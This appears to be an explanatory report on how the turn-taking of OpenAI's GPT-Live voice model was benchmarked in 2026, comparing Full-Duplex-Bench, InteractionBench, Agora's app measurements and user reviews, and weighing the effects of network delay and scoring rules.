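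The response times need similar care. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that the benchmark records a delay of zero if a system starts talking before the user's turn ends. Moshi's average delay at turn ends was exactly zero in Kim's test, which could mean either that its timing was perfect or that it was already talking.

Scores can also differ from one test to another. NVIDIA reported that its public release of PersonaPlex took the floor in 43% of the recorded pauses, nine percentage points more than Kim found for what is presumably the same model. A 30-point gain is much larger than that difference, so the test set-up is unlikely to explain it.

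### Version 1.5: someone speaks while the system is speaking

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on overlapping speech. It uses 499 clips of synthetic speech, played while a system is answering. The user interrupts in 200 clips, murmurs something like "mm-hmm" in 99, and talks to someone else in 100. In the remaining 100, a stranger talks in the background.

One of the clips has the user say "Hey Grandma, I'm fine. Don't worry." To make it sound as if the user has turned away from the phone, Lin and colleagues lowered the volume by 8 decibels, dulled the high frequencies and added two faint echoes. GPT-4o then reads a transcript of what the system said afterwards and assigns one of four labels:

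- **Respond**: the system answers the remark, perhaps with "Glad to hear you're fine." Here this is a mistake.
- **Resume**: it carries on with its answer, which is correct.
- **Uncertain**: it asks something like "Were you talking to me?", which is acceptable.
- **Unknown**: it says something irrelevant or falls silent.

The benchmark also times two things:

stop latency = moment the system stops − moment the user starts

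response latency = moment the system speaks again − moment the user finishes

GPT-4o Realtime, OpenAI's developer model from December 2024, stopped talking quickly in these clips, but in 91% of them it then replied to words meant for another person. If the remark to Grandma lasted from 4.0 to 6.0 seconds into the answer, a system with GPT-4o Realtime's average times would fall silent at 4.18 seconds and speak again at 7.16 seconds.

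A short stop latency is good after an interruption but bad in the other three situations, where the system should keep talking. The labels do not show whether it did. After a murmured "mm-hmm", GPT-4o Realtime got the correct label, "Resume", in 70% of clips, but on average it stopped talking 0.21 seconds after the murmur began and started again 1.32 seconds after the murmur ended.

### How an average can hide a weakness

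The next table gives the share of clips each system handled correctly, counting only "Respond" as correct for interruptions and only "Resume" for the rest. The last column is a simple average of the four shares, which Lin and colleagues did not calculate.

| System | Answered an interruption | Continued after "mm-hmm" | Continued when the user spoke to someone else | Continued through background speech | Average |
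|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Sonic (Amazon) | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 77.5% |
| Gemini Live (Google) | 33% | 93% | 99% | 30% | 63.8% |
| Freeze-Omni (open source) | 72% | 80% | 25% | 25% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o Realtime (OpenAI) | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% | 38.5% |
| Moshi (Kyutai) | 50% | 6% | 19% | 7% | 20.5% |

Nova Sonic has the best average because it mostly kept talking whatever happened, which is correct in three of the four situations, but this also made it the worst at responding to a real interruption. GPT-4o Realtime has a low average because it stopped for almost everyone, though someone alone in a quiet room would probably have preferred it.

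The same arithmetic applies to gains. If GPT-4o Realtime had improved by 60 points each on speech to another person and background speech, its average would have risen by 30 points with no change in how it handled interruptions or murmurs.

### What OpenAI's 30 points cover

OpenAI's headline sentence mentions "Full Duplex Bench performance" without specifying a version. The accompanying charts cover the four subjects of version 1 (pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and acknowledgments), the four kinds of overlap in version 1.5, and how soon the reply starts after the user finishes. OpenAI describes the gains in response time and "interactive behavior" as large.

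Two more charts cover tool use in response to hesitant speech, the subject of *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Among the six systems in that study, a GPT-Realtime model completed the most tasks (60%) and interrupted least often (13.5%). A turn-based model can therefore compete strongly on some tests. In OpenAI's version of this comparison, GPT-Live-1 handed the work to another model, Terra, so the task scores reflect Terra's abilities as well as GPT-Live's timing.

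Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines turn-taking, pauses, interruptions and short interjections into one weighted average. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, GPT-Realtime-2 led the company's ranking on this average with 96.1% when set to minimal reasoning. That score leaves less than 4 points for improvement, so OpenAI's 30-point figure must come from different clips, scoring rules or settings, unless GPT-Realtime-2.1 was far worse than its predecessor.

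Settings also affect the results. In Bastani and Modarressi's test, the turn detector affected how often GPT-Realtime started speaking during pauses. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which detector GPT-Realtime-2.1 used.

### GPT-Realtime-2.1 is not Advanced Voice

The 30-point difference does not show how much ChatGPT Voice improved, because the comparison was with GPT-Realtime-2.1, one of the models companies use to build their own voice products. ChatGPT users moved to GPT-Live from Advanced Voice, which is also turn-based but is a different product. OpenAI compared GPT-Live with Advanced Voice in the July ratings, which used people's preferences rather than Full-Duplex-Bench.

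How large an improvement looks can depend on the comparison. Agora did test the two ChatGPT modes against each other, and found that GPT-Live's median response time was only 205 milliseconds shorter than Advanced Voice's.

OpenAI also added features for the developer release, so the tested model may not behave exactly like the one in the app. The September scores are for GPT-Live-1. ChatGPT moved to GPT-Live-1.1 in October, and developers got that model on 19 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times* (自由時報) in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

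Another limitation is that the speech in all of these benchmark clips is fixed in advance, so the "user" never reacts to the system. If a system cuts in during a pause, the recording continues, whereas a person might stop, start again or give up on the sentence.

### Speak's language learners

In OpenAI's announcement, Speak, which sells voice-based language tutoring, reported almost 80% fewer interruptions in its first tests of GPT-Live-1 than with earlier turn-based systems. This gave learners more time to think.

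Language learners often pause mid-sentence to search for a word, so a model that can detect an unfinished sentence should do much better with them than a timer.

But OpenAI does not report the number of learners or lessons, their languages, how Speak recognized an interruption, or which systems it used for comparison, so the figure is hard to judge. A fall of 80% could mean going from 50 interruptions per 100 turns to 10, or from five to one, which would feel very different to a learner.

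There is also no figure for how quickly GPT-Live replied once learners had finished, so a system that simply waited longer could explain the 80% result. In TurnBench, OpenAI's semantic detector mistook about 97% fewer pauses for turn ends than its silence-based detector, but it also missed most of the real turn ends. Speak may well have seen better timing without that drawback, and GPT-Live's design makes this plausible, but the 80% figure alone isn't enough to establish it.

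Another reason for caution is that Speak is a customer OpenAI chose to quote in an announcement meant to sell the product. The announcement also quotes Yelp, which uses GPT-Live-1 to answer restaurants' phones. Yelp reports better turn-taking and callers who speak in fuller sentences, but gives no numbers.

### What developers can control

Developers can shape GPT-Live's pace, tone and conversational style in the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before a conversation. A tutoring company could ask for slow speech and few interjections, and a restaurant could ask for short, brisk replies. These instructions are requests, and GPT-Live has no equivalent of the 500-millisecond setting in OpenAI's older silence detector. OpenAI has not published tests of how reliably a prompt changes GPT-Live's timing.

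Companies cannot retrain GPT-Live on their own calls either, because OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-Live 1*, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. A clinic whose patients often speak slowly can say so in the prompt but can't train the model on recordings of them.

OpenAI also says in the announcement that GPT-Live-1 "natively supports turn detection", so developers can keep building around explicit turn boundaries. This seems to conflict with its statement a month earlier that it had removed the turn detector from the audio path. Most likely, the boundaries describe the conversation but don't control when the model speaks. An application could use them to divide a transcript or decide when to save a record. OpenAI does not say this explicitly, and it tells developers in its evaluation guide that the interface sends no authoritative signal when a turn ends.

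Waiting while a caller is silent also costs money. OpenAI charges five cents per minute for the voice session, billed by the second, and bills the background model separately. A 30-second pause while a caller looks for a diary adds 2.5 cents to the bill.

### How OpenAI tells developers to measure timing

OpenAI's guide *Voice agent evaluation* starts from the problem that GPT-Live's turns have no fixed boundaries. Speech, interruptions and background work can all overlap, so a test has to run without pausing and place them on one continuous timeline. The tester works out afterwards whose turn it was.

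For timing, the guide recommends these measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Response rate | The share of finished requests that get a spoken reply before a deadline chosen by the tester |
| Response latency | The average time from the end of the caller's speech to the start of the reply, leaving out replies that missed the deadline |
| Interruption rate | The number of times the assistant interrupts, divided by the number of caller turns that called for a reply |
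| Silence during delegation | The total silence, and the longest single silence, while another model is working |

None of these measures is enough by itself. The latency figure excludes late replies, so a system that answers half of the requests quickly and the rest far too late can still appear fast. A holding phrase also counts as a reply. If GPT-Live says "let me look" after half a second and then goes quiet for seven seconds, its measured latency is half a second, and only the last measure shows the wait.

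The same request can produce a different conversation each time, so OpenAI advises running every test repeatedly and reporting the median and the 90th percentile, the value that nine runs out of ten stay below. These percentiles apply to the average for each run, not to single replies. A run with nine replies after 0.8 seconds and one after four seconds averages 1.12 seconds. If every run went like that, the reported 90th percentile would also be 1.12 seconds, with no sign of the four-second wait. Negi and colleagues warn in their survey that a low average can hide long stalls. To find them, developers also have to check individual replies.

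The guide raises the difficulty in three stages, called crawl, walk and run. Crawl uses a synthetic voice making a single request, and walk uses a recording, preferably of a real person. In one of the requests, the caller asks for a table for two on August 7 and immediately corrects the date to August 6. To pass, the assistant must make exactly one booking, for August 6, and confirm it only after it has gone through. OpenAI scores timing and task success separately, because an assistant that starts to answer at "August 7" has made a timing mistake but can still pass the task if it picks up the correction.

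Only the run stage can test whether the assistant yields, handles acknowledgments and recovers after an interruption, because its caller, which is also based on GPT-Live, can react. Both sides can talk at once, and no outside program assigns their turns, which makes the conversation more natural than a recording. But two similar models may share habits, such as how long they wait before speaking, and Kim, Cho and colleagues found that smooth exchanges depend heavily on the partner. An assistant that takes turns smoothly with another GPT-Live model may still interrupt a hesitant person. OpenAI suggests human evaluation for qualities such as naturalness once the automated tests are stable, but treats it as optional.

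The standard measures also do not count how often the assistant says "mhmm" at a suitable moment or how often it stops talking because the caller spoke, two behaviors that OpenAI promoted in July. A developer would have to add a test to find out whether GPT-Live keeps listing restaurants after the caller murmurs "okay".

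## Autumn 2026: an independent test of GPT-Live's timing

In November 2026, researchers at AveraLabs, which is also developing a full-duplex voice model, published a test of GPT-Live's turn-taking. They compared GPT-Live with six other voice systems on their benchmark, InteractionBench. GPT-Live had the highest timing score, passing 121 of 140 items (86%). But the recordings included about 1.5 seconds of network delay, and with that delay removed, GPT-Live passed 78 (56%).

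### How the test works

Every system receives the same recordings of a synthetic voice, streamed in real time. The test software records the system's speech on a second track. A speech recognizer marks when each word starts and ends, and a program compares the two tracks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether a system passes when the result depends on meaning, such as whether a reply answers the user's new question.

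The benchmark has 221 items in thirteen scenarios, including logic puzzles, whispering and memory in long conversations. Six of the scenarios test the turn-taking behaviors that OpenAI promoted:

| Scenario | What the user says | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the user | A long story, for instance about repainting a bedroom | It gives at least one short acknowledgment and never speaks for more than three seconds or ten words at a stretch |
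| Waiting through a pause | "So I was thinking about", 1.5 seconds of silence, "maybe repainting the living room this weekend" | None of its words begins during the silence, and it speaks afterwards |
| Taking its turn | "What's the capital of France?" | It starts between 50 milliseconds before and 2.5 seconds after the user's last word |
| Continuing after an acknowledgment | A request to explain photosynthesis, then two murmurs such as "ok" and "mhm" during the answer | The murmurs do not derail its answer |
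| Yielding to an interruption | A request to explain the stock market, then a sudden question about tomorrow's weather | It is speaking when the user cuts in, and what it says next addresses the new question |
| Staying quiet | The user thinks aloud, then asks for help | It says nothing until the user asks, then gives the right answer |

The first five make up the timing score. The benchmark counts staying quiet as a spoken task because a pass also requires a correct answer.

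He and colleagues recorded GPT-Live-1 through OpenAI's developer interface on 11 September, the day after its release to developers. They had recorded the other systems in the second half of August. GPT-Live-1, GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ran on their companies' servers, and the researchers reached all three through the same proxy, an intermediate server. GPT-Realtime-2.1 used a silence detector with a 500-millisecond limit. Moshi, PersonaPlex and another open model, Freeze-Omni, ran on the researchers' own machines. The seventh system was a cascade with simulated reply times.

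### Scores at the user's end

The next table gives the results as a user on the researchers' connection would have heard them. Each system had one attempt per item, and a few runs are missing for GPT-Realtime and Gemini. The brackets contain 95% Wilson confidence intervals, the ranges of underlying pass rates that fit each result.

| Scenario | GPT-Live | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|
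| Acknowledging the user | 12 of 20 (39–78%) | 2 of 20 (3–30%) | 9 of 18 (29–71%) |
| Waiting through a pause | 23 of 30 (59–88%) | 26 of 30 (70–95%) | 13 of 28 (30–64%) |
| Taking its turn | 29 of 30 (83–99%) | 28 of 30 (79–98%) | 27 of 28 (82–99%) |
| Continuing after an acknowledgment | 29 of 30 (83–99%) | 14 of 28 (33–67%) | 24 of 29 (65–92%) |
| Yielding to an interruption | 28 of 30 (79–98%) | 27 of 30 (74–97%) | 29 of 29 (88–100%) |
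| Staying quiet | 7 of 10 (40–89%) | 8 of 10 (49–94%) | 7 of 10 (40–89%) |

GPT-Live's clearest strength is that it keeps talking when the user murmurs "mhm", which OpenAI had not promised in July. The murmur disrupted one of its 30 answers, compared with half of GPT-Realtime's. That gap is 47 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 25 to 64, so chance is unlikely to explain it. GPT-Live's 14-point lead over Gemini is less certain, with an interval from 3 points behind to 31 ahead.

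The murmurs differed slightly between systems. GPT-Live received pairs drawn from six expressions, including "right" and "I see", while GPT-Realtime and Gemini always received "ok" and then "mhm". The score also measures only whether the system continued the same answer, so a system could pause briefly, resume where it left off and still pass.

GPT-Live also gave acknowledgments far more often than GPT-Realtime and about as often as Gemini. It never took over the user's story, so in the eight stories it failed, it presumably said nothing. A single "mhm" anywhere in the story was enough to pass, so this result doesn't show how well GPT-Live timed its acknowledgments.

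On pauses, GPT-Realtime passed three more items than GPT-Live, but 30 items are too few to rank the two. The interval for the difference runs from 29 points in GPT-Realtime's favor to 10 points in GPT-Live's. GPT-Live's 30-point lead over Gemini on pauses is more certain, with an interval of 5 to 51 points.

All three systems nearly always replied in time when the user finished a question. The median delay was 1.21 seconds for GPT-Live, 1.46 for GPT-Realtime and 1.12 for Gemini, all much longer than a person's.

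They also handled most interruptions correctly, although the user typically interrupted GPT-Live 2.9 seconds into its reply and the other two less than a second into theirs. GPT-Live's 28 passes include five that the researchers corrected by hand because the software had skipped very short answers such as "Twelve".

The test of staying quiet has only ten items, too few to separate the three systems. The results still show that GPT-Live does not always obey instructions, which is consistent with the warning on OpenAI's help page. It failed three times, but He and colleagues do not say how often it spoke too early and how often it answered wrongly.

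In another scenario, the user is practicing English and wants the system to interrupt at the first grammar mistake. No system corrected the user within the required 50 to 300 milliseconds after the mistake. GPT-Live made the correction before the end of the sentence in two of ten items, and GPT-Realtime and Gemini never did. GPT-Live can therefore interrupt when asked, but it rarely does so in time to be useful.

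None of the thirteen scenarios tested slowing down on request. The closest scenario was whispering on request, which GPT-Live did in two of ten items and Gemini in eight. When the user whispered for a reason such as a sleeping baby, GPT-Live never lowered its own voice. These results concern loudness and tone, and a model that fails at both could still slow down well.

### The same recordings without the network delay

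The researchers timed all of this at the client, the computer that plays the user's part. For a hosted system, those times include network delay and any buffering along the way. Unlike the other two hosted services, GPT-Live also provides the start time of each stretch of speech on its server's clock. He and colleagues found that GPT-Live's speech appeared at the client a median of 1.47 seconds after the server's start time. They then scored the timing items again using the server's clock.

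| Scenario | At the client | On the server's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the user | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Waiting through a pause | 23 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Taking its turn | 29 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Continuing after an acknowledgment | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Yielding to an interruption | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| All timing items | 121 of 140 (86%) | 78 of 140 (56%) |

GPT-Live loses 43 passes, 42 of them in pauses and turn changes. Small samples cannot explain a drop this large. Two passes out of 30 give a confidence interval of 2 to 21%, far below the interval of 59 to 88% at the client.

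The pause about the living room shows how one decision can both pass and fail. Suppose GPT-Live begins to speak 0.4 seconds after the user says "about", and the delay is the median 1.47 seconds:

| Event | On the server's clock | At the client |
|---|---|---|
| The user stops after "about" | 0 s | 0 s |
| GPT-Live starts speaking | 0.40 s | 1.87 s |
| The user goes on with "maybe" | 1.50 s | 1.50 s |
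| Result | Fail, because GPT-Live spoke during the pause | Pass, because no word began during the pause |

The pause in the test lasts 1.5 seconds, only slightly longer than the delay, so anything GPT-Live starts to say more than 0.03 seconds into the pause will usually reach the client after the user has resumed speaking.

A pass at the client is weak evidence that GPT-Live waits for the user to finish. The rule, as He and colleagues word it, does not penalize speech that begins after the user has resumed. In the example, a real person would hear GPT-Live start talking over "repainting the living room", but the item would still pass. Bastani and Modarressi counted such cases separately.

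Delay probably also contributed to GPT-Realtime's 26 passes. Its detector had a 500-millisecond silence limit, so the 1.5-second pause should have triggered a reply nearly every time. It took a median of 1.46 seconds to reply to finished questions, about as long as the pause. In Bastani and Modarressi's test, an earlier GPT-Realtime model with the same limit stayed silent at only 2% of pauses.

The cascade failed all 30 items because its simulated replies always came 1.2 seconds after the user stopped speaking, inside the 1.5-second pause. Another 0.4 seconds of delay would have moved the start of every reply out of the pause, but the system would have been no better at recognizing that the user hadn't finished.

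GPT-Live's 56% is more fairly compared with the scores of models run on the researchers' own machines, which had almost no delay. Of these, PersonaPlex scored 68%, Freeze-Omni 57% and Moshi 41%. GPT-Realtime scored 70% and Gemini 77%, but those scores still include an unknown delay, so they should not be ranked with GPT-Live's.

The turn-change results on the server's clock look less damaging when compared with human timing. In 21 of 30 items, GPT-Live started its answer 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before the user had finished the question. The benchmark fails any answer that starts more than 50 milliseconds early, but people in the TurnBench recordings started a median of 151 milliseconds before the end of the previous turn. GPT-Live was evidently predicting the end of the question, as human listeners do. This also offsets part of the network delay. OpenAI may have trained the model to start early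 for this reason, but it has not said so.

GPT-Live spoke in 28 of 30 pauses after unfinished phrases such as "So I was thinking about", where the grammar shows that more is coming. Predicting the end of a turn is useful for complete questions such as "What's the capital of France?"

### What a shorter delay would change

Every connection adds some delay, so no user hears GPT-Live with exactly the timing recorded on the server. Most users' experience should fall between the two columns, and a shorter delay affects turn changes and pauses differently.

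For turn changes, a 0.45-second delay would be enough to bring all 21 early answers inside the benchmark's window. A user with that delay would hear very quick replies, some slightly overlapping the last word.

When the user pauses, a shorter delay makes the interruption come earlier. With a delay of half a second, the speech in the worked example would reach the user 0.9 seconds into the pause, while they were still thinking. With a delay of 1.47 seconds, it arrives after they have resumed speaking. GPT-Live interrupts the user in both cases, although the benchmark treats the two very differently.

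How long the delay is for ChatGPT's users remains unclear. InteractionBench connected to GPT-Live through a proxy, using WebSocket, a general-purpose internet connection. The app uses WebRTC and the audio system that Uberti and Malkani describe, which OpenAI built to reduce delay, so one might expect a shorter delay there. But when Agora tested the app on an iPhone in July, GPT-Live's replies began about 1.1 seconds after the user stopped speaking, close to the 1.21 seconds in InteractionBench.

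On the server's clock, GPT-Live started speaking roughly a quarter of a second before the question ended. If it had done the same in the app, half a second of delay would have produced replies about 0.25 seconds after the question. Agora measured 1.1 seconds, so either the total delay in the app was also well over a second, which would make the client scores a fair guide to the app, or the model waits longer before speaking in the app, which would mean the server-clock scores exaggerate ChatGPT's tendency to speak too soon. Testing pauses might have shown which explanation is right, but Agora did not do this.

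As in Full-Duplex-Bench, the user is a recording that cannot react, so the test captures GPT-Live's first decision but not how it and a live user would recover from a mistake.

### How far to trust the scores

The instructions may have encouraged GPT-Live to interrupt. In every scenario, He and colleagues told the three hosted systems to jump in and correct grammar if the user asked them to. No user asked for corrections in the pause items, but by the server's clock, GPT-Live sometimes spoke during the pause with remarks such as "You don't need a comma". It seems to have misapplied the instruction. GPT-Live might do better with ordinary instructions, but the researchers have not repeated the test without this one.

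The researchers also had to reconstruct GPT-Live's timeline. The developer interface sends audio without timestamps and leaves out silence, so joining the pieces would place later speech too early. The researchers instead placed each piece at the time it arrived, as OpenAI's evaluation guide does. They had not logged the position of the first piece, so they estimated it and corrected the estimate using three items recorded later. GPT-Live's pause score at the client could be from 21 to 23 given the uncertainty in that correction, which makes little difference.

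Over long conversations, the server's clock drifted from the user's recording by a median of 6% of the elapsed time. If short items drift at the same rate, the error after four seconds is about a quarter of a second. That could change some verdicts on turn changes, where the limit is 50 milliseconds, but it is much smaller than the 1.47-second delay.

When He and colleagues relaxed their strict pause rule to allow short acknowledgments, GPT-Live's score measured at the client rose from 23 to 25, and GPT-Realtime's stayed at 26. They don't report a score under the relaxed rule using the server's clock, so some of the 28 failures there may be only short acknowledgments.

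The pauses are also long. In TurnBench, the median pause inside a turn lasted 0.51 seconds, about a third as long as the silence in this test. A shorter pause gives a model less time to make a mistake. All of the speech is synthetic English without background noise, mostly in a single voice. The test therefore doesn't measure GPT-Live's promised focus on the user's voice, and it provides little evidence of how the model handles people who hesitate with an "um" or a drawn-out word.

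AveraLabs may have an interest in the outcome. *An LLM Is All You Need*, published by the same team in the same month, reports that the team's own system passed 88 of 140 timing items (63%), which is below GPT-Live's score at the client but above its score on the server's clock. The paper also cautions that differences of a few points between systems are within normal run-to-run variation. He and colleagues have released the recordings and verdicts, so others can check the scoring.

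### Agora's test in the ChatGPT app

He et al. found no earlier published benchmark results for GPT-Live, but Agora had measured it in the ChatGPT app in July, in the same session as the older voice modes.

| Measure | GPT-Live | Advanced Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to reply | About 1.1 s | About 1.3 s |
| Standard deviation of reply times | 104 ms | 489 ms |
| Time to fall silent after an interruption | About 1.4 s | About 0.9 s |
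| Stopped because of background speech | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Stopped because of a cough | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Answered background voices unprompted | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Extra delay when 10% of the user's audio packets were lost | 314 ms | 2,448 ms |

GPT-Live might feel faster than a 0.2-second improvement suggests because it nearly always took about the same time to reply, while Advanced Voice sometimes took one second and sometimes more than two. However, Agora counted the first sound of any kind as the reply, including phrases such as "let me check that".

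GPT-Live kept talking through all 30 samples of background speech. The intervals for the rate of unwanted stops are 0 to 11% for GPT-Live and 49 to 81% for Advanced Voice, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best independent evidence that GPT-Live handles nearby conversations better than Advanced Voice does while speaking.

It also took half a second longer to stop when the user actually interrupted. Agora attributes this partly to the model waiting for enough evidence that the interruption was deliberate, though the network and the app also contribute. Its total of 1.4 seconds is close to the 1.48-second median for people in TurnBench, but a user who urgently wants the assistant to stop may still find it slow.

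In four of 30 ten-second periods, GPT-Live replied to people in the background who were not talking to it, a problem the older modes never had. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 30%. GPT-Live could ignore other voices while it was speaking, but while listening it sometimes mistook them for the user.

Agora's engineers also noticed that GPT-Live continued what it was saying when they murmured "mhmm", but they didn't count how often. GPT-Live's 29 passes out of 30 on InteractionBench support that impression. The packet-loss result needs more caution, because Agora sells networks designed to prevent such losses and so has a reason to emphasize them. Agora also tested only one level of loss, in one place, during launch week.

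### Scores from Artificial Analysis

Blake (2026) reports in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* that Artificial Analysis had also included GPT-Live-1 in its overall speech ranking by 19 September. The company's separate turn-taking score uses only part of Full-Duplex-Bench, according to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*.

InteractionBench also tests the four behaviors in that score. The next table compares Artificial Analysis' November *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* with InteractionBench's client scores, leaving out the systems' own acknowledgments. The leaderboard has two entries for each model, with different reasoning settings or, for GPT-Live, different background models.

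| System | Artificial Analysis | InteractionBench, same four behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 94.9% and 97.3% | 109 of 120 (91%) |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 92.7% and 95.7% | 95 of 118 (81%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 72.3% and 74.3% | 93 of 114 (82%) |

GPT-Live scored higher than this version of Gemini in both tests, but the results for GPT-Realtime differ. It scored almost the same as GPT-Live in Artificial Analysis's test but ten points lower in InteractionBench, mainly because the user's murmurs disrupted so many of its answers. GPT-Live's two scores differ by 2.4 points, although the same voice model decides when to speak in both, so differences of that size between systems are probably not meaningful.

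Neither test shows a gain over GPT-Realtime-2.1 close to the 30 points that OpenAI reported on Full-Duplex-Bench. The part of that benchmark that Artificial Analysis uses leaves out giving acknowledgments, background speech and remarks to other people, so much of OpenAI's gain may come from those.

Artificial Analysis also asks people to complete the same task, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unnamed systems and choose the one they prefer. It converts these choices into chess-style ratings. GPT-Live-1's two entries are rated 1027 and 1037, about 100 points above GPT-Realtime-2.1. On the usual chess scale, that gap means people would choose GPT-Live over GPT-Realtime-2.1 roughly 64% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has a much lower turn-taking score than GPT-Live but higher ratings, at 1062 and 1089. Participants judged the whole call, including the voice and the quality of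 the help, and their choices evidently did not depend on timing alone.

Google released a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Live, on 15 September, four days after He and colleagues recorded GPT-Live. The new model scores 96.1% on Artificial Analysis' turn-taking measure, so GPT-Live's lead over Gemini in InteractionBench may already be out of date. All of these tests used GPT-Live-1, which ChatGPT replaced with GPT-Live-1.1 in October.

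## July to December 2026: GPT-Live in everyday use

Much of the early coverage of GPT-Live relayed what OpenAI had told reporters. The Verge's *ChatGPT’s upgraded voice mode is better at shutting up* drew on a press briefing where OpenAI research lead Kundan Kumar called GPT-Live-1 OpenAI's "smartest voice model". Engadget's launch report repeated the announcement's promises about interruptions, acknowledgments and noise. These articles show what OpenAI wanted the model to do, but they don't report tests of it. A few writers did use GPT-Live and described what happened.

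### Reports from people who used it

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, had preview access to GPT-Live in the iPhone app for a few weeks before launch. Willison found it very impressive and once talked with it for an hour while walking a dog. But it sometimes interrupted to laugh at remarks that weren't jokes, which Willison found "rude and condescending".

Willison went back through the transcripts and traced the laugh to a series of questions about where owls go before dusk, including "The owls exist, right?" The model may have mistaken the playful wording for a joke. A short laugh can work as an acknowledgment, like "mhmm", because the speaker can keep talking through it. But unlike "mhmm", which suits almost anything a person says, a laugh is right only if the listener has understood both the remark and its tone. Advanced Voice could also laugh, but only during its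 own turn.

Willison reported the problem, and OpenAI apparently made some changes, after which it happened less often. OpenAI can therefore probably adjust how readily the model makes such sounds, though users have no setting for it.

Engadget's *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations*, published in August, reported that ChatGPT no longer cut people off mid-sentence and that users could interrupt it. The writer, who usually prefers typing, had held a few long conversations with it. With longer questions, ChatGPT almost seemed to anticipate what the writer would say next. This fits the InteractionBench recordings, in which GPT-Live usually began its answer slightly before the question ended.

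Paying users can also choose how much reasoning the model does. According to Engadget, the Medium and High settings add "a split second or two" of delay compared with the default, Instant. The writer didn't mind the delay, but someone who finds GPT-Live slow may have picked a higher setting.

ZDNET's tester came to a similar view, according to AInauten's short summary of the review, *I tested ChatGPT's Live Voice upgrade, and it almost felt human*. The tester found that GPT-Live waited through pauses more naturally and interrupted less than the older modes, though it still sounded recognizably synthetic.

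These accounts agree, but a few conversations can't show that GPT-Live "no longer cuts you off". If it interrupted one pause in 50, someone who paused 40 times would still have a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of never being interrupted.

The reviews are more useful for ruling out a very high rate of interruption. On the server's clock, GPT-Live spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses in InteractionBench. If it did that in the app whenever someone stopped to think, Engadget's writer would almost certainly have noticed, because even a delayed reply would have overlapped with the next words. Both results can still be right, because the test used unusually long pauses and its instructions may have encouraged the model to interrupt.

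Neither Willison nor Engadget's writer describes asking ChatGPT to stay quiet or using it somewhere loud. Willison's hour-long conversation took place outdoors, but his post doesn't mention noise. Agora's measurements are therefore better evidence on background voices than any of these reviews.

Complaints are harder to sort by model. In the forum thread *Feature Request*, one poster wrote that speaking slowly is a "sure-fire way" to make ChatGPT fail the Turing test, and another had given up on voice altogether. Both were describing Advanced Voice, so their posts don't establish whether GPT-Live still cuts people off. The day after GPT-Live launched, TechRadar's *I've spent hours with ChatGPT's new voice mode and am already impressed* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged a number of early bugs. OpenAI's help page is the clearest source on continuing interruptions.

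### The limits OpenAI acknowledges

By mid-November, OpenAI's help page described several situations in which Live, the ChatGPT mode that uses GPT-Live, could still get the timing wrong or fail to do what the user wanted.

| Situation | What may happen | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The user pauses for a long time | Live may start to reply | Ask it at the start to wait until called on |
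| The user has asked Live to wait | A long pause, background speech or another sound may still trigger a reply | Use Dictation, which records a prompt to edit and send as text |
| There is noise or another voice nearby | Live may interrupt the user or stop its own reply | Use headphones, a quieter room or the iPhone's Voice Isolation setting |
| Several people are talking | Live may answer a remark meant for someone else | Keep to one-on-one conversation, Live's main purpose |
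| The user and Live talk at once | Live may mishear, and the transcript may differ from what was said | Repeat or type the important detail |
| The user wants an exact speaking speed | Live has no precise control for this | Ask for faster or slower speech |

The problem with several speakers could easily come up in the restaurant example if one friend turns to the other and asks, "Is seven too late for you?" A person at the table would know from the speaker's gaze who the question was for. GPT-Live has only the sound and the conversation so far, and its user might well ask it a question about the booking time. In Agora's test, it sometimes answered background voices that were not talking to it.

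If GPT-Live took a murmured "okay" as permission, it might send an email or confirm a booking that the user was still considering. To guard against this on the web and on phones, OpenAI doesn't let Live accept spoken approval. When an action needs approval, the user has to give it on the screen.

The app also has a mute button, which keeps sounds like a friend's voice or a passing bus from reaching the model. It doesn't fully replace Standard Voice's hold button, which users held to signal that their turn was still going on. A muted microphone presumably gives GPT-Live only silence, and a long silence can trigger a reply. Someone who wants to think aloud for five minutes without any response would do better with Dictation.

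OpenAI also suggests turning up the volume if ChatGPT interrupts or stops speaking. This could help someone who mistakes quiet speech for silence. But turning up a loudspeaker also sends more of ChatGPT's voice toward the microphone, so the advice probably works best with headphones.

### What GPT-Live-1.1 changed

OpenAI's release note of 15 October lists more natural accents, new voices and a wider range of short phrases for telling users that the model is searching. None of these changes concerns when the model speaks or how well it waits through a pause. A month later, OpenAI's help page named GPT-Live-1.1 as the current model and still carried the warnings about interruptions.

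The new voices include French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish. Conversation in these languages may require different timing as well as a different accent. In the ten-language study, Danish speakers left much longer gaps before answering than Japanese speakers did, so a wait that feels natural in Danish could seem slow in Japanese. OpenAI did not say whether GPT-Live adjusts its timing to the language, and InteractionBench used only English.

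The release note is consistent with smaller, unlisted changes to timing. OpenAI seems to have reduced the unwanted laughter during Willison's preview without announcing a new model, so a user who notices fewer interruptions in November than in July may be right.

### The retirement of Advanced and Standard Voice

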